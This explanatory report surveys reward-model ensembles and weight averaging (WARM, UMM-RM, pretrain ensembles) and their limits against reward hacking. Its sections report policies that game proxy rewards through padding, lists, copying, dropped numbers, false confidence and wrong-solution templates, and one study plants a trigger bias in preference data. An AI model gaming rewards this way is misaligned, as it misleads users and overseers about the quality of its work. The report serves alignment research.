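Google DeepMind used "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and BOND in the reinforcement learning for its Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. Some of the rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback.

The report does not describe the improvements or test the models without them. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 1338 in blind human comparisons on Chatbot Arena, up from 1220 for Gemma 2, but Google had also changed the architecture, the training data and much else. Google also rewarded the models for code that ran correctly and for correct answers to mathematics problems. These checks do not use a learned preference model, so averaged reward models were only one of several sources of reward.

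It is less clear whether Google still uses the methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which lists Ferret and Ramé among the core contributors, describes the post-training only as similar to Gemma 3's and does not mention WARM or WARP.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM*, from December 2025, creates the variety within a single training run. It makes eight copies, or experts, of the SFT model's feed-forward layers. One shared expert processes every piece of text, while a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preferences, the method merges the eight experts into one by weighted average. The shared expert gets 75% of the weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons determines how the others split the rest.

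Lingling Fu and Yongfu Xue compared their merged reward model with WARM and with four-member ensembles, using 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The versions trained with four or six routed experts generally achieved higher gold rewards than both. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for the ensemble, and the merged model scored responses as fast as a single one.

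Their gold rewards still declined after peaking but stayed well above the single model's. Merging did not always improve results. With six routed experts, the merged model's gold reward peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising until training ended at 3,000 steps.

The comparison was a weak test of WARM, which averaged only three reward models, trained with different learning rates. Fu and Xue also trained the gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes and failed to penalise them.

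## Errors that all the reward models share

Combining reward models cancels only the mistakes on which they differ. Write each model's error as c + u, where c is common to all the models and u is the model's own. Averaging the scores of M models leaves c as it was and divides the variance of u by M. The earlier formula for the variance of the average error, with the shared part ρσ² written first, is

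σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

When the correlation ρ between the models' errors is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the variance of their average error never falls below half of σ², the variance of a single model's error. Averaging five such models reduces the variance as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it as much as averaging two independent ones.

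Afrin and Shihab applied this to best-of-n sampling. If extreme errors are rare, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the combined error. If σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this bound at n = 1,000 is 3.7 points for a single model, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for an unlimited number. The bound reaches 3.7 at n = 100,000 for five models and at n = 1,000,000 for an unlimited number. Extra models therefore allow more optimisation before the possible overrating reaches the same size, but it still grows as n increases.

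Optimisation also favours shared errors. Suppose one trick adds 1 point to the score from only one of five reward models, while another adds 0.3 to the scores from all five. The first raises the average by 0.2 and the second by 0.3, so a policy trained on the average gains more from the second. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement widens the gap, because these rules cut the reward for the first trick but not for the second.

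Scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Five models that each add a point for flattery give the same scores as five accurate models would if flattery really made answers better. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved that, in general, detecting a shared error takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for ensembles, deriving a rate at which averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. The derivation starts from a proof that gains carry over to the true reward when the proxy reward is close to it, but a shared error keeps the proxy from getting close, however many models the average includes.

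### Varying the pretraining

To see how far reward models' errors depend on their pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five models of each size differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

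A finetune ensemble combines five reward models that share one pretrained model, while a pretrain ensemble combines five that were pretrained separately. The reward models in WARM and in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues differed only in their fine-tuning.

Two of the tasks, TL;DR (Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues) and Helpfulness (conversations with an assistant), used human preferences. The third came from *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), which trains a policy to write news summaries that agree with the article. The reward comes from a model that predicts whether one text supports another, so the task does not need preference pairs. Ferret was the paper's second author, and Eisenstein and colleagues also thank him for helping to build the infrastructure for their experiments.

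The reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. On TL;DR, the XL models ranked 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one model picked the best of 64 summaries. That model gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Rescoring with a model from the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as rescoring with a model from different pretraining.

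The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best-of-64 summary beat a summary from the SFT model. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and the judge was a larger T5-XXL reward model with about 11 billion parameters.

| Reward models | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Finetune ensemble | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

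Varying the pretraining helped at every model size, but increasing the size helped more. A pretrain ensemble of five large models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did about as well as a single XL model with 3 billion. On Helpfulness, the ensemble did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%. A pretrain ensemble also requires five pretraining runs, which take far more compute than five rounds of fine-tuning.

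### Delay in reinforcement learning

The next table gives Eisenstein and colleagues' control rewards on TL;DR for three weights λ on the KL penalty, again with T5-XXL as the judge and the mean as the combining rule. The penalty constrained the policies least at λ = 0.01.

| Size | Reward models | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Single model | −0.397 | −0.458 | −1.784 |
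| Base | Finetune ensemble | −0.389 | −0.456 | −1.310 |
| Base | Pretrain ensemble | −0.366 | −0.343 | −0.817 |
| Large | Single model | 0.758 | 1.511 | 1.429 |
| Large | Finetune ensemble | 0.779 | 1.659 | 1.562 |
| Large | Pretrain ensemble | 0.858 | 1.852 | 2.037 |
| XL | Single model | 0.787 | 1.590 | 1.728 |
| XL | Finetune ensemble | 1.073 | 2.088 | 2.356 |
| XL | Pretrain ensemble | 0.964 | 1.997 | 2.366 |

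At base size, every policy got worse when λ fell from 0.03 to 0.01, though the pretrain ensemble lost much less than the single model. At large size, the single model and the finetune ensemble had passed their peak, while the pretrain ensemble was still gaining. This pattern fits the view that pretrain ensembles delay the decline. The table doesn't show whether the large and XL pretrain ensembles would have declined under a weaker penalty, because 0.01 was the weakest tested.

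The benefit of separate pretraining almost disappears at XL size, where the two ensembles finish at 2.356 and 2.366. The researchers still favour pretrain ensembles because these tend to reach a given quality at a lower KL. The gain was clearest on Helpfulness with base-size models, where lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the control reward from 1.028 to −0.349 for a single model and from 1.503 to 0.041 for a finetune ensemble, but only from 1.750 to 1.220 for a pretrain ensemble.

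The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, which was not trained on that data, to compare the XL policies' responses with the SFT model's. Ensembles still beat single models in this evaluation, but it showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the KL grew.

### Five hacks that survived

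Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' writing had drifted far from the training data. They found five, using large-size reward models, and the pretrain ensemble prevented none of them:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
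- The summaries also copied more, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post doubled.
- On the factuality task, summaries became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which gave them fewer details to get wrong.

The TL;DR policy whose summaries doubled in length was trained with large reward models and λ = 0.01. The pretrain ensemble's control reward was still rising in that setting. Some of that rise may be reward hacking, if the T5-XXL judge also scored longer summaries too highly. However, longer summaries and lists are not always worse, and no people rated these outputs.

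Penalising disagreement does little here because the models extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five reward models add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for the same padding. The average bonus is 1.0 and the variance is 0.005, so subtracting half the variance still leaves 0.9975. Ensemble members often disagree when comparing responses of similar quality but disagree too little about responses unlike anything in their training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses.

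This also helps to explain why the combining rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. In the XL best-of-64 test, the pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of comparisons with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum. On TL;DR, cautious rules did slightly better in some tests with base-size and large models. In the Helpfulness run with λ = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the base-size pretrain ensemble's control reward from 1.220 to 0.636. Separate models can fit the random label noise in Coste and colleagues' data differently, but they are more likely to all learn human raters' consistent habits, which leaves little disagreement to penalise.

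### Agreement and tension with WARM

Ramé and colleagues accept much of this in *WARM*. They write that if every reward model relied mainly on summary length, the averaged model would probably do so too. They also acknowledge that WARM, unlike a prediction ensemble, cannot combine models with different pretraining, so it lacks the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

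The two papers are harder to reconcile on why averaging works. WARM favours features that every run learned, and Ramé and colleagues compare this to research on invariance, which looks for patterns that hold across different environments because such patterns are more likely to be causal. But WARM's training runs share a pretrained model and a set of comparisons, so they are not different environments, and a tendency to reward length can be as consistent across them as the ability to recognise quality. The five hacks came from tendencies that persisted even across separate pretraining.

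The argument would be stronger for averaging reward models trained on labels from different groups of people, which Ramé and colleagues suggest but did not test. If only one group preferred long answers, averaging would tend to weaken that preference. A developer could also average the fine-tuned models within each pretrained family and combine the scores across families. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, which would make this easier to try.

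### Later tests of averaging and ensembles

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a bias that enters through the preference data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" when the prompt included "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

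Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the chosen answer contained the word in 41% of the preference pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched cases. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

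Every reward model trained on those pairs would be exposed to the same pattern, so averaging would cancel little of the resulting error. Hahm and colleagues report that WARM, two other specialised reward models and repeated rounds of training all failed to fix the problem without making the answers worse. However, part of the problem lies outside the reward model. The share of answers containing "AI" also grew under best-of-n with independent reward models that had no such bias, because the better answers contained the word more often.

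Mixing models from different developers does not guarantee safety either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was rewarded when evaluators judged its solutions to mathematics problems correct. The researchers averaged the verdicts of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging made the reward smoother, but true accuracy still fell after an initial improvement, while the reward kept rising. The language model had found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators judged correct.

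This ensemble was more varied than the T5 ones, but its members were general language models rather than reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was also the policy. Most of the evaluators, but not necessarily all, gave high scores to the bad templates, so using the minimum score instead of the mean might have ruled out some of those templates.

Averaging works better when the models are biased in different directions. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studied image inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of a picture. Its reward models had different biases about brightness, composition and colour, and averaging their preferences gave the best results and the most resistance to reward hacking. The researchers suggest that the biases cancelled out.

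Separately developed language reward models can share a weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open ones on pairs of a good response and a version altered to exploit reward models. The models' average rates of preferring the good response ranged from 68% to 84%, and each model had weak categories. On hedge stripping, an attack that removes expressions of doubt, one model chose the good response only 21% of the time and another 40%. An ensemble of those two would probably reward false confidence as well. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

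### Remedies aimed at the bias

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward model learn a stronger link between a prompt's intent and the reward. They collect four responses to each prompt, mostly from different language models, and train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from any one of them. The four responses tend to share what the prompt asked for but vary in padding and flattery, so the decoder's error measures how far a response strays from the request. The researchers use this error to adjust the reward model's training loss.

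This approach also relies on what stays constant, but it compares responses written by different models, where style can vary more than it does across WARM's training runs. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in length, the score rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, where 50% would mean no preference between the two responses.

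The effect on the selected answers was smaller. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted win rate did not change. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, because a good refusal can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues left WARM out of their comparison because it requires training several reward models, so it is unclear which method reduces length bias more.

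Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the reward model as the policy moves. They retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the weight is

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / (π_SFT(y⁺|x) π_SFT(y⁻|x)).

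In practice they flatten these weights heavily, since the raw weights would vary too much. After two rounds of retraining, the win rate against reference summaries, measured with a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and from 47.3% to 75.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one.

Much of the gain may come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate set of runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The method can make the reward model more accurate on the policy's current responses, but it uses no new labels, so it cannot correct a preference for length in the existing ones.

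Penalising a known bias directly can push the policy towards another one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an increasing penalty on length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, training changed neither measure. One plausible reason is that short answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models often give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

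Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the policy's starting model. They surveyed 30 published works on bias fixes, and none reported enough evidence to tell the two kinds of fix apart.

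They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different models, and measuring how long, confident and flattering its answers are, as well as their quality. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found their five hacks by examining what the trained policies wrote.
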